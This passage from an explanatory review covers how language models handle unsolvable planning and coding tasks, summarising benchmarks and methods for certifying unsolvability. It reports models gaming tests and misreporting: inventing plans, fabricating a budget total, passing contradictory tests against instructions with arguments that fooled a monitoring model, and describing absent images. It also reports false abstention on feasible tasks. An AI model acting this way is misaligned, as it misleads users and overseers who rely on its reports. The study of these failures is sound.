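One Gripper task accounts for 13 of the 22 offline detections. Neither gripper is free at the start and neither holds a ball, so the robot can never pick anything up. Each task had 24 offline attempts, so the models recognised this one as impossible slightly more than half the time, but recognised the other nine in only 9 of 216 attempts, about 4%. The Gripper task is unusually easy to recognise because a solver finds the obstacle as soon as it looks for a legal way to pick up a ball. In a delivery problem with a missing truck, a solver can write many legal steps before reaching the obstacle.

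The prompt included instructions for reporting an unsolvable task, so it can't explain these failures as it might explain some of o1's. Lack of planning skill can't fully explain them either, since GPT-4o, when prompted to reason step by step, solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks but recognised 3 of the 10 unsolvable ones. Offline, models that missed an unsolvable task usually invented a plan. In about nine in ten online misses, the agent kept going until it took an illegal action, without admitting failure or claiming success.

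Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested only models without reasoning training: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. They chose these models because other researchers had developed the prompting methods and agent designs for models of this kind, and they warn that reasoning models may behave differently. The 8.9% figure dates from October 2026, when all four models were already old.

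### Current reasoning models on everyday problems

Reasoning models released in 2026 did far better in *BANGLAPLAN* (Masud, Alam and Islam, 2026). The researchers wrote 1,000 problems in Bangla about everyday life in Bangladesh, such as planning journeys, filling rosters and sharing out relief rice. Of these, 256 have no solution. The prompt gave one format for a solution and another for saying that none exists.

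The researchers changed a single number or rule to make problems infeasible, often only narrowly. In one example, a student has to print her exam card, which takes 10 minutes, at a shop that opens at 8:00, and then travel for 25 minutes. She can arrive by 8:35, which is in time if the gate closes at 8:45 but too late if it closes at 8:30. A model has to do the calculation to recognise such a problem, because the wording isn't odd.

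The table gives the detection rate, the rate of false abstention and the difference between them. A model that says "infeasible" at random has the same rate on both kinds of problem, so its difference is zero, however many infeasible problems it happens to catch. (Statisticians call this difference Youden's index.)

| | Detection | False abstention | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.6% | 0.8% | 98.8 |
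| GPT-6 Luna | 92.2% | 2.6% | 89.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning on | 90.2% | 2.0% | 88.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning off | 64.1% | 41.0% | 23.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | 39.5% | 21.8% | 17.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, reasoning off | 30.9% | 16.5% | 14.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2% | 4.0% | 2.2 |

The two Qwen3.5-27B rows are the most informative because they compare the same model with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, it called nearly half of all problems infeasible, often wrongly. When it reasoned, it caught more of the infeasible problems and rejected almost no feasible ones.

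AbstentionBench had found that reasoning models decline to answer less often than the models they came from. The two results are compatible. Most of AbstentionBench's questions lack an answer for reasons that calculation can't fix, such as a missing fact or an unclear intention, but a model can discover that a timetable fails by five minutes by working it out. Switching reasoning on also measures the effect of reasoning before an answer, not the effect of the training that taught the model to reason.

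GPT-6.1 Sol invented a solution to one of the 256 infeasible problems. Its purchases cost 61,800 taka, one taka over budget, but it reported the total as 60,300. It may have added incorrectly or made up a total to fit the budget, and the answer alone isn't enough to tell which.

Masud and colleagues conclude that difficulty affects planning more than detection of infeasible problems. GPT-6 Luna's share of correct plans fell from 96% on easy problems to 69% on hard ones, while detection held fairly steady across the models. The comparison is uneven, though, because a model had to produce the single best plan for a feasible problem, with every tie broken as instructed, but only had to choose the right label for an infeasible one.

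There are two other reasons not to apply the 99.6% to planning tasks like those given to o1. First, people determined which problems were infeasible. A second person solved each problem independently and Claude Opus 5.5 checked the result, but no program proved infeasibility. Second, many of the conflicts involve a budget or deadline, so a solver can look for the best possible plan and see that it still misses the limit. Skill at planning then directly helps the solver detect infeasibility, which it doesn't necessarily do in Blocksworld.

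### When no single condition gives it away

Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, used problems made impossible by a combination of many preferences. In one kind, the model must match members of two groups, say students and tutors, who rank each other, with ties allowed. A matching is "super stable" if no student and tutor who aren't matched with each other would both be at least as happy together as with their assigned partners.

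Such a matching may not exist. For example, if two students and two tutors are all indifferent, then whichever way they are paired, the first student and the other student's tutor would be just as happy together, which breaks the rule. The conflict is much harder to spot with larger groups and mixed preferences, but known algorithms can quickly determine whether a solution exists. The researchers could therefore generate random cases and keep equal numbers with and without a solution.

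The tests covered GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. With 10 participants or items, GPT-5.2 identified infeasible cases well, apparently by heuristics and near-exhaustive search. With 30, it did no better than the other models. This drop is roughly what one would expect from near-exhaustive search, because ten people can be paired with ten others in about 3.6 million ways, and thirty with thirty in more than 10³².

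Telling the models that they could report that no solution exists raised their detection rate, but it also made them reject more feasible cases, so it didn't reliably improve their ability to tell the two apart. But when the same models had to choose from a list of finished solutions, they chose "none of the above" too rarely when the list had no valid solution, and never when it had one. A general reluctance to abstain therefore can't explain both results.

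The researchers gave GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b up to two retries, each with an explanation of what was wrong with the last solution. This helped considerably in a housing market, where the models usually proposed an allocation that they could correct using the feedback. It barely helped in the matching problems, because the models tended to abstain falsely, declaring the case infeasible at once, so there was no solution to criticise.

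Allowing models to call a problem unsolvable has a large effect in mathematics too. In *More Capable, Less Faithful*, Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026) translated ReliableMath, an English benchmark of 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, into French and Greek. The unsolvable variants lack a necessary fact or contain a contradiction. When the prompt only asked for a solution, two Qwen3 models identified about a quarter of the unsolvable problems, and most of the others did much worse. A prompt that explicitly allowed this answer raised the rate sharply for every model.

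These were instruction-tuned models, so the rates don't describe reasoning models. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict from a model's activations whether a problem was solvable. On unsolvable problems in English, the classifier's prediction matched the written answer of Google's Gemma 4 31B in 27% of cases under the plain prompt and 76% with permission. They describe the activations as the model's belief about solvability, which goes further than the evidence, as with the probe in the study by Liu and colleagues. The figures do show that the plain prompt hid much of the models' ability to identify unsolvable problems.

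### Programs that pass when they shouldn't

A planning model can't make an invalid plan pass VAL, because VAL runs separately and applies fixed rules. An agent that writes software often has access to the tests used to grade its work. On an impossible task, both can admit failure or invent a result, but the agent can also pass the tests in a way that violates the instructions.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often this happens. They took programming tasks from two benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written specification. In the "one-off" version, a single test expects the wrong result. In the "conflicting" version, one test expects the right result and another expects a different result from the same input. The instructions said to follow the specification, to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to modify the tests. A correct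 program still exists, but it fails the altered tests, so a model can pass them only by violating the specification or the instructions.

GPT-5 passed 54% of the tasks on the conflicting version of SWE-bench, which consists of real repairs to large software projects, and 76% on the one-off version. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming puzzles. The one-off figure for SWE-bench may include some good-faith readings of the task, because a description of a software fault can be vague and a programmer may take a test as evidence of what the user wants. That explanation is less plausible for the conflicting version, in which two tests require different results from the same input.

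GPT-5 failed the tests on the other 46% of the conflicting tasks, but it didn't necessarily admit a problem each time. Those failures could include honest reports, correct programs submitted without comment and unsuccessful attempts to satisfy the tests.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference on the simpler tasks. With the loosest instructions, GPT-5 and o3 each passed more than 85% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. Telling them to stop and explain any faulty test reduced the rate to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. On SWE-bench, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

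One reason may be that the procedure worked against the instruction to stop. Agents had to complete a fixed number of turns, and after each failed submission they received the test results and continued. When Zhong and colleagues let agents flag the task for a human and end the attempt, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Performance on the original, possible tasks declined only slightly, so the models can't have been flagging everything, and apparently they could already identify many of the conflicts. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

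Models defended some of the improper solutions with arguments like those o1 gave for its plans. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote one program that contradicted its specification and argued that this was needed for backward compatibility, so that older software would continue to work. Claude Opus 4, which was monitoring for cheating, accepted the argument. On the SWE-bench tasks, monitors of this kind caught between 42% and 65% of the improper passes.

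### Missing images and broken tools

According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or wholly infeasible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some coding tasks needed hardware or a network connection that wasn't available. In other tasks, the tools returned errors or the user's request lacked an essential part.

One of the evaluations removed every image from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. A model that describes a chart it hasn't received is inventing the answer. OpenAI counted a response as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions:

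| | o3 | GPT-5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| *Deceptive responses (lower is better)* | | |
| Missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| *Unanswerable questions declined (higher is better)* | | |
| AbstentionBench | 44% | 53% |

In the first two tests, o3 usually invented a result, while GPT-5 usually did not. The improvement was greatest in situations that closely resembled GPT-5's training. On AbstentionBench, which covers many other kinds of unanswerable question, GPT-5 still answered nearly half of the questions it should have declined. OpenAI does not report false refusals alongside these rates, such as how often GPT-5 claimed that an image was missing when it was there.

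These results are consistent with GPT-5's high rates in ImpossibleBench. A model without an image has no test to satisfy, so it must either say that the image is missing or make something up. A coding agent can pass its tests, and ImpossibleBench counts a pass against it even if the agent openly explains what it did.

Anthropic runs its own impossible coding and computer-use tasks. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates of "hacking", or getting a task counted as done by improper means:

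| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no special instruction | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, told not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Computer use, neutral instruction | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Computer use, told not to hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model did better in every row, and a plain instruction helped it a good deal. All the coding rates are multiples of 2.5%, so each could come from as few as 40 attempts, in which case the difference in the first row would be only three attempts. Oddly, Opus 4.6 hacked more often on the computer tasks when told not to. Published rates like these can also be wrong. Anthropic (2025) had to correct its figures for impossible coding tasks in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

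Whether tool-using agents notice that a task is impossible also depends on the type of obstacle. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) found that models noticed explicit conflicts between constraints much more often than missing information. The prompt states these conflicts, so a model can notice them without ruling out any plans. GPT-5 was the most robust model overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly when the researchers removed a required tool, and Google's Gemini models did poorly when the researchers removed an image.

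### What a fair test needs

A fair test needs proof that its unsolvable tasks cannot be solved. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) tried to make agent tasks infeasible by hiding tools that appeared essential. The best of nine models continued with 23.5% of these tasks, which were counted as errors. But GPT-5.5 was also scored as correctly completing 223 tasks labelled infeasible, and the small model Qwen3.5-9B as completing 678. Either those tasks had another solution or the checker accepted wrong answers. An agent that continues with such a task may be right to do so, which makes the error rate hard to interpret unless these tasks are removed.

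ImpossibleBench checked that its altered SWE-bench tasks were impossible by running the original solution and an unchanged program against each altered test, and discarded the task if either passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. The check doesn't prove that the remaining tasks are impossible, because some other program might satisfy both the specification and the tests. In a small planning domain, a program can prove that a task is impossible by searching every reachable state.

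The test also needs solvable tasks that differ from the unsolvable ones only in the feature that makes them unsolvable. Otherwise a model may learn to react to strange goals or long prompts. The two versions of the gate task, one with the gate closing at 8:30 and the other at 8:45, are a good pair. The test should include many different pairs, since one Gripper task accounted for more than half of the offline detections in the planning study.

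The prompt should permit the model to say that no solution exists, so that the test measures whether the model can tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones. Ideally, researchers would also run the test without that permission, which is closer to ordinary use because people who ask for a plan seldom add that there might not be one. The procedure has to accept "no solution exists" as an answer instead of sending the model back to try again. It should also offer a separate answer for "I couldn't find a plan", which neither the planning study nor BANGLAPLAN did.

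Finally, the score has to count both the impossible problems a model misses and the feasible ones it wrongly rejects. In BANGLAPLAN, translating the problems into English doubled Qwen3.5-4B's detection rate, from 30.9% to 62.5%, but false abstention rose from 16.5% to 48.3%, so the difference between the two stayed at about 14 points. Training the smallest Qwen3.5 model on correct answers raised its detection rate from zero to 95.2% on problems held back for testing, but it also rejected 89.5% of the feasible ones, because it had mostly learned to give the shortest answer in its training data.

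How heavily to penalise a false claim of impossibility is a matter of choice, and the choice affects what a model learns. Under right-or-wrong grading, calling a task unsolvable pays when s < 1 / (1 + p), where *s* is the chance that the task is solvable and *p* the chance that the model would then solve it. If a false claim costs *c* points, the condition becomes

(1 − s) − cs > sp, or s < 1 / (1 + p + c)

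For a weak model with p = 0.1, the threshold is 91% without a penalty, 62.5% with c = 0.5 and 32% with c = 2. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) tried both penalties in training and found the predicted effect. The heavier penalty lowered the detection rate from 75.8% to 69.4%, because the model became too reluctant to call anything unsolvable.

The best tests so far each have a limitation. The planning study used a formal model for every task but tested no reasoning models. BANGLAPLAN tested current reasoning models but relied on people to decide which problems were infeasible. The matching problems have reliable labels and were given to reasoning models, but they aren't planning tasks, and the models date from 2025. None of these studies tested whether a model that detects 99.6% of impossible rosters and budgets can also recognise a Sokoban puzzle with no solution.

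## Checking a plan, and proving that none exists

VAL can check a plan that a language model proposes, but a claim that no plan exists needs a proof. Researchers have also built tools for such claims, though these are much less well known.

### Propose, check, try again

In a generate-and-test loop, a model proposes a plan, and an external verifier runs it and reports the first fault. The model then tries again with that report in its prompt until the verifier accepts a plan or the budget runs out. The Arizona State group introduced this arrangement as LLM-Modulo in a position paper, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). The model contributes guesses and general knowledge, and the verifier guarantees correctness. The group calls it LRM-Modulo when a reasoning model makes the guesses.

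o1-preview's faulty 22-action plan for six blocks can serve as an illustration. If the model made only the smallest repair each time, the loop would go like this:

| Round | Change to the plan | VAL's result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (first proposal) | fails at step 4, stack B C, because C is not clear |
| 2 | put B on the table at step 4 | fails at step 19, pick-up B, because B is not clear |
| 3 | delete steps 5 and 6, which put D on B | valid, 20 actions |

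The first report contains no information about the second fault, which occurs fifteen steps later. The model also has to work out that the problem at step 19 began at step 6.

Asking a model to check its own plans is a poor substitute for an external verifier. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models made their plans worse by criticising them, while sound external verifiers improved the plans. In their own online tests, which used models without reasoning training, adding a critic to a standard agent design didn't help.

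### What the loop added for o1

In October 2024, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, ran the loop on five test sets. They planned for at most ten rounds and stopped earlier if the score levelled off or the bill grew too large. These are the results for o1-preview, with costs for each whole set:

| Test set | One attempt | With the loop | Rounds | Cost, one attempt | Cost, loop | Expected limit for blind retries |
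|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 20 to 40 steps (110) | 23.65% | 98.2% | 7 | $52.12 | $139.36 | 85% |
| Sokoban (55) | 12.7% | 43.6% | 7 | $42.89 | $203.38 | 61% |
| Graph colouring (50) | 64% | 94% | 10 | $26.65 | $56.16 | over 99% |
| Travel planning (180) | 10% | 65% | 10 | $68.21 | $431.75 | 65% |
| Trips through ten cities (200) | 4% | 15.5% | 4 | $131.26 | $535.49 | 15% |

The loop gives a model more attempts as well as information about its mistakes, and the last column helps to separate the two. If a model ignored the reports and had the same chance *p* of success on every attempt, the share of problems it solved within *r* rounds would be

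1 − (1 − p)ʳ

If some problems are harder than others, the expected share is lower still, because the model uses up its retries on the hard ones. On the long Blocksworld problems, blind retries should leave at least 16 or 17 of the 110 unsolved. o1-preview left two, so the verifier's reports must have helped. On the other sets, the loop did no better than blind retries might have, give or take half a percentage point. The reports may have helped there too, but we can't tell from these figures. Valmeekam and colleagues say that nobody outside OpenAI can know how o1 used the feedback, since its traces were hidden.

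The loop made the Blocksworld runs 2.7 times as expensive in total but lowered the cost of each correct plan from about $2.00 to $1.29. In Sokoban, the cost per correct plan rose from about $6 to $8.50. A weak generator gains fewer percentage points. o1-mini went from 0.9% to 10% on the long Blocksworld problems in four rounds. On easier tasks, a cheap model in a loop can be better value than a reasoning model alone. GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, reached 97% on a calendar-scheduling test for $2.48 with up to 50 rounds, while o1-mini alone reached 94% for $2.70.

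These results all come from older models. The most similar experiments with newer ones tested GPT-5-Thinking on the 8-puzzle and DeepSeek R1 on Blocksworld with misleading names. Both models' scores more than doubled with at most three rounds of feedback, but neither experiment repeats the 2024 test. Newer models also solve many long problems at the first attempt, so the loop has less room to improve their scores there.

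### When there is no plan to find

On an unsolvable task, the verifier rejects every plan the model invents, so the user never receives one. This improves on o1-preview alone, but the loop can't succeed, and the rejections don't show when to stop. At o1-preview's average price of 47 cents an attempt on the long Blocksworld problems, ten rounds would cost nearly $5 and produce no answer.

The failure of a loop is still evidence, and one can work out how strong. Let *s* be the share of tasks that are solvable and *q* the share of those that the loop solves. When the loop comes back empty-handed, the chance that the task is unsolvable is

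(1 − s) / (1 − sq)

If half the tasks are unsolvable, a task for which the loop finds no plan has a 98% chance of being unsolvable when the loop is as good as o1-preview's on Blocksworld, and a 64% chance when it is as good as o1-preview's on Sokoban. If only one task in twenty is unsolvable, those chances fall to 75% and 9%. So in a hard domain where most tasks have solutions, a loop's failure to find a plan is weak evidence that the task is unsolvable, and in any domain it never proves that no plan exists.

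One could let the model end the loop by declaring the task impossible, but VAL can't check that declaration. A system that accepts it unchecked will give up on solvable tasks whenever the model wrongly calls them impossible.

### Searching all 125 states

For a small task, a program can prove that no plan exists by checking every state that legal actions can reach. One example is the tower of four blocks whose goal requires C on D and D on C. Four blocks can stand in one tower in 24 ways, in two towers in 36, in three towers in 12, and all separately in one, for a total of 73 arrangements. If the hand holds a block, there are four choices for that block and 13 arrangements of the other three, which adds 52 states and brings the total to 125.

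The program starts from the initial state, applies every legal action, and adds each new state to a list. It repeats this from each state it adds until it finds no new ones. Unlike the loop, this search ends, because the program uses the list to avoid exploring the same state twice. In 19 of the 125 states C is on D, and in 19 others D is on C. No state has both, so no plan exists.

The trouble is how fast the number of states grows:

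| Blocks | States |
|---|---|
| 4 | 125 |
| 5 | 866 |
| 10 | about 105 million |
| 20 | about 6 × 10²⁰ |

A program that examined a billion states a second would need about 19,000 years to check every state of a 20-block problem, the size of the largest problems in the 2024 test. When the goal contradicts itself, this search is unnecessary because the contradiction already shows that no plan exists. In domains without such a shortcut, a proof has to cover many states at once.

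### A set that no action can leave

In *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning*, Eriksson, Röger and Helmert use a Sokoban puzzle to explain how to prove that no plan exists. A box stands against an outer wall. The worker can push it along the wall but can never get behind it to push it away. If the goal square is not along that wall, the puzzle is unsolvable, and one can see this without listing any sequences of moves.

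In general, the proof consists of a set of states *S* that meets three conditions:

1. The initial state is in S.
2. No goal state is in S.
3. Any legal action in a state in S leads to another state in S.

A plan would have to start inside the set and end outside it, which condition 3 rules out. A property that actions preserve in this way is called an invariant.

For the four-block tower, S can be defined as every state that follows two rules. The first is that C on D and D on C are not both true, and the second, from the earlier proof, is that exactly one fact is true of each block's top. The first rule alone meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because it allows a state in which the hand is holding D while C sits on D, with C clear. Stacking D on C is legal in that state and leads to the forbidden pair. The second rule excludes the state because D is both held and underneath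 C, and all three conditions then hold. The same two rules work for 400 blocks.

Every unsolvable task has at least one suitable set, which contains all the states that legal actions can reach from the start. Exhaustive search finds that set, but finding one with a short description is difficult. A planner can combine exhaustive search with short descriptions. In another of the Sokoban puzzles, the first push sends the box to either the upper or the lower wall, and it can never return to the middle row. A planner that recognises both walls as dead ends only has to search the states where the box hasn't moved yet. The proof then combines the states with the box on the upper wall, those with it on the lower wall, and the few that the planner searched.

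### Certificates for a separate program to check

A planner that reports a task as unsolvable may contain a bug. A certificate removes the need to trust the planner, because it records the planner's set S in a form that a separate, simpler program can test against the three conditions. Eriksson and colleagues extended Fast Downward to produce such certificates. With one method of guiding the search, the original planner found 212 tasks unsolvable within 30 minutes each. The extended version produced certificates for 136 of them, and the checker verified 123 within four hours each. With a second method, the planner found 223 tasks unsolvable, the extended version produced 191 certificates, and the checker verified 155. Every certificate the checker finished testing was valid, and the rest failed for lack of time or memory. A user would therefore have had to trust the planner's result without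 verification for about four in ten tasks under the first method and three in ten under the second.

Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, write the proof as inequalities over variables that are 1 for true and 0 for false. This suits the four-block example nicely. The goal becomes

on(c, d) + on(d, c) ≥ 2

and the invariant implies

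on(c, d) + on(d, c) ≤ 1

No assignment satisfies both. VeriPB, a general-purpose proof checker, can verify each step of such an argument even though it has no features specific to planning. Dold and colleagues also track cost, so a certificate can prove that no plan costs less than a given bound. For Sussman's anomaly, VAL could confirm that the six-action plan works, and a certificate could confirm that no shorter plan does.

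Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) write in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* that a plan is usually short and serves as its own certificate, while a certificate of unsolvability can be exponentially long in the size of the task. Short certificates could be guaranteed only if two classes of problem, NP and PSPACE, turned out to be the same, which few computer scientists expect. Some plans are also long, such as the 32,767-move solution to Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. The worst case for certificates need not be typical, as the 400-block tower shows. But Sokoban is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, so large unsolvable puzzles of that kind are likely to need long certificates.

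Another option is to prove mathematically that the planner itself is correct. *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (2020) does this for the part of a planner that turns a task into a logical formula. Verifying the planner avoids long certificates, but it takes a lot of work, and a verified program usually runs more slowly than an unverified one.

Certificates could be used in a generate-and-test loop for impossible tasks. A model could propose a set S, and a checker could report which condition fails and which action leads out of the set. In the four-block example, the checker would first report the nonsensical state with D in the hand. Eriksson and colleagues get their certificates from planners, and it is an open question how often a reasoning model could find a suitable set. The loop might end without an answer, but a set that passed would prove that no plan exists, however the model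 found it.

### Letting a planner do the work

A model can also translate the problem into PDDL and have a conventional planner solve it. The planner then returns a plan or, if its search finishes without finding one, proves that none exists. This approach works well if the translation is right.

Monti and colleagues tested the arrangement on very simple Sokoban puzzles, each with a single box in a straight corridor between 5 and 100 squares long. They call it LLM-Modulo, although the model writes the task description and not the plan. People had already written and checked the game's rules in PDDL, so the model had to supply only the map, the starting positions and the goal. A parser reported malformed descriptions, and a planner had 60 seconds to find a solution. Of the models they tried, only GPT-5-mini could use the tools properly. Others, including DeepSeek R1, struggled to write coherent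 PDDL or didn't stop calling the tools.

In 320 runs, GPT-5-mini made only seven syntax errors. In most of its failures, it wrote well-formed PDDL that described a different puzzle. The planner often returned a plan that moved the worker in the right direction but stopped before the box reached its goal, apparently because the model had miscounted the squares. VAL would have accepted such a plan if given the model's own PDDL to check against. Monti and colleagues caught the errors because they had the correct solution to every corridor.

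A mistranslation as small as one missing fact can also make a solvable task look impossible. In Sussman's anomaly, for example, nothing is on B at the start, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. If the PDDL translation leaves out the fact that B is clear, a planner will treat it as false. The hand then can't pick up B or put anything on it, and no action can make B clear. A planner would correctly report that the PDDL task has no solution, and a certificate of unsolvability would pass every check, even though the original blocks problem is solvable.

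A false claim that a task is impossible is harder to catch than a bad plan, because the user probably won't try the task. With a plan for the wrong corridor, the user sees the box stop short when they carry it out. A readable certificate offers some protection against false claims of impossibility. Here it would depend on the claim that B is never clear, and anyone who looks at the table can see that nothing is on B.

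The opposite error, finding a plan for an unsolvable problem, matters at least as much. In Monti and colleagues' system, an unsatisfiable task produces an error message, and the model can then rewrite its PDDL and try again until it has failed three times. This was reasonable because all their corridors had solutions. With an unsolvable puzzle, the same procedure could lead the model to change the description until a plan appeared. o1 did something similar in natural language when it decided that "on" could mean "somewhere above".

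Wang and Abdulaziz convert planning tasks in which actions take time and can overlap into a notation for which fast checking programs already exist. They don't have to trust the fast program, because a verified checker tests its certificate. An error in the conversion could still make the result wrong, so they used a theorem prover to prove the conversion correct. Nobody can do the same for a translation from English, because English has no exact definition of what a sentence requires.

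### Writing down the problem first

Kumar and Rana (2025), in *Model-First Reasoning LLM Agents*, propose a lighter remedy that uses no planner, verifier or extra training. They first prompt the language model to list the objects in the problem, the properties that can change, the actions with their preconditions and effects, and the constraints, and tell it not to attempt a solution. They then prompt it for a plan that uses only this description. They argue that many planning failures come from a missing or unstable representation of the problem rather than from bad reasoning.

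Kumar and Rana's evidence is weak. They gave several models, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, tasks like scheduling medication and planning routes, then picked examples and rated the answers themselves. They rated constraint violations "Medium" for ordinary step-by-step reasoning and "Low" for their own method, but give no counts of tasks or errors. They claim in the abstract that their method "substantially reduces" violations and that ablation studies, which remove one part of a method at a time, confirm why. A handful of selected examples can't support either claim, and they acknowledge that they ran no exhaustive benchmark.

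The o1 experiments also count against the theory. The prompts for the unsolvable Blocksworld tasks already contained a complete PDDL description, with every object, precondition and effect, but o1-preview still invented a plan for 54% of the tasks. An explicit description was evidently not enough, though o1 might have done better if it had written the description itself.

The proposal makes more sense for requests in everyday language, where listing the facts might reveal that a patient's weight or a truck's location is missing. A person could also correct the written description before planning began. But if the model then plans from its own description, nothing checks the plan, and a claim that no plan exists is as hard to trust as before. If the description were in PDDL, VAL could check the plan and a planner could look for a proof that none exists, but there would be the same risk of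 mistranslation that GPT-5-mini ran into in the corridors.
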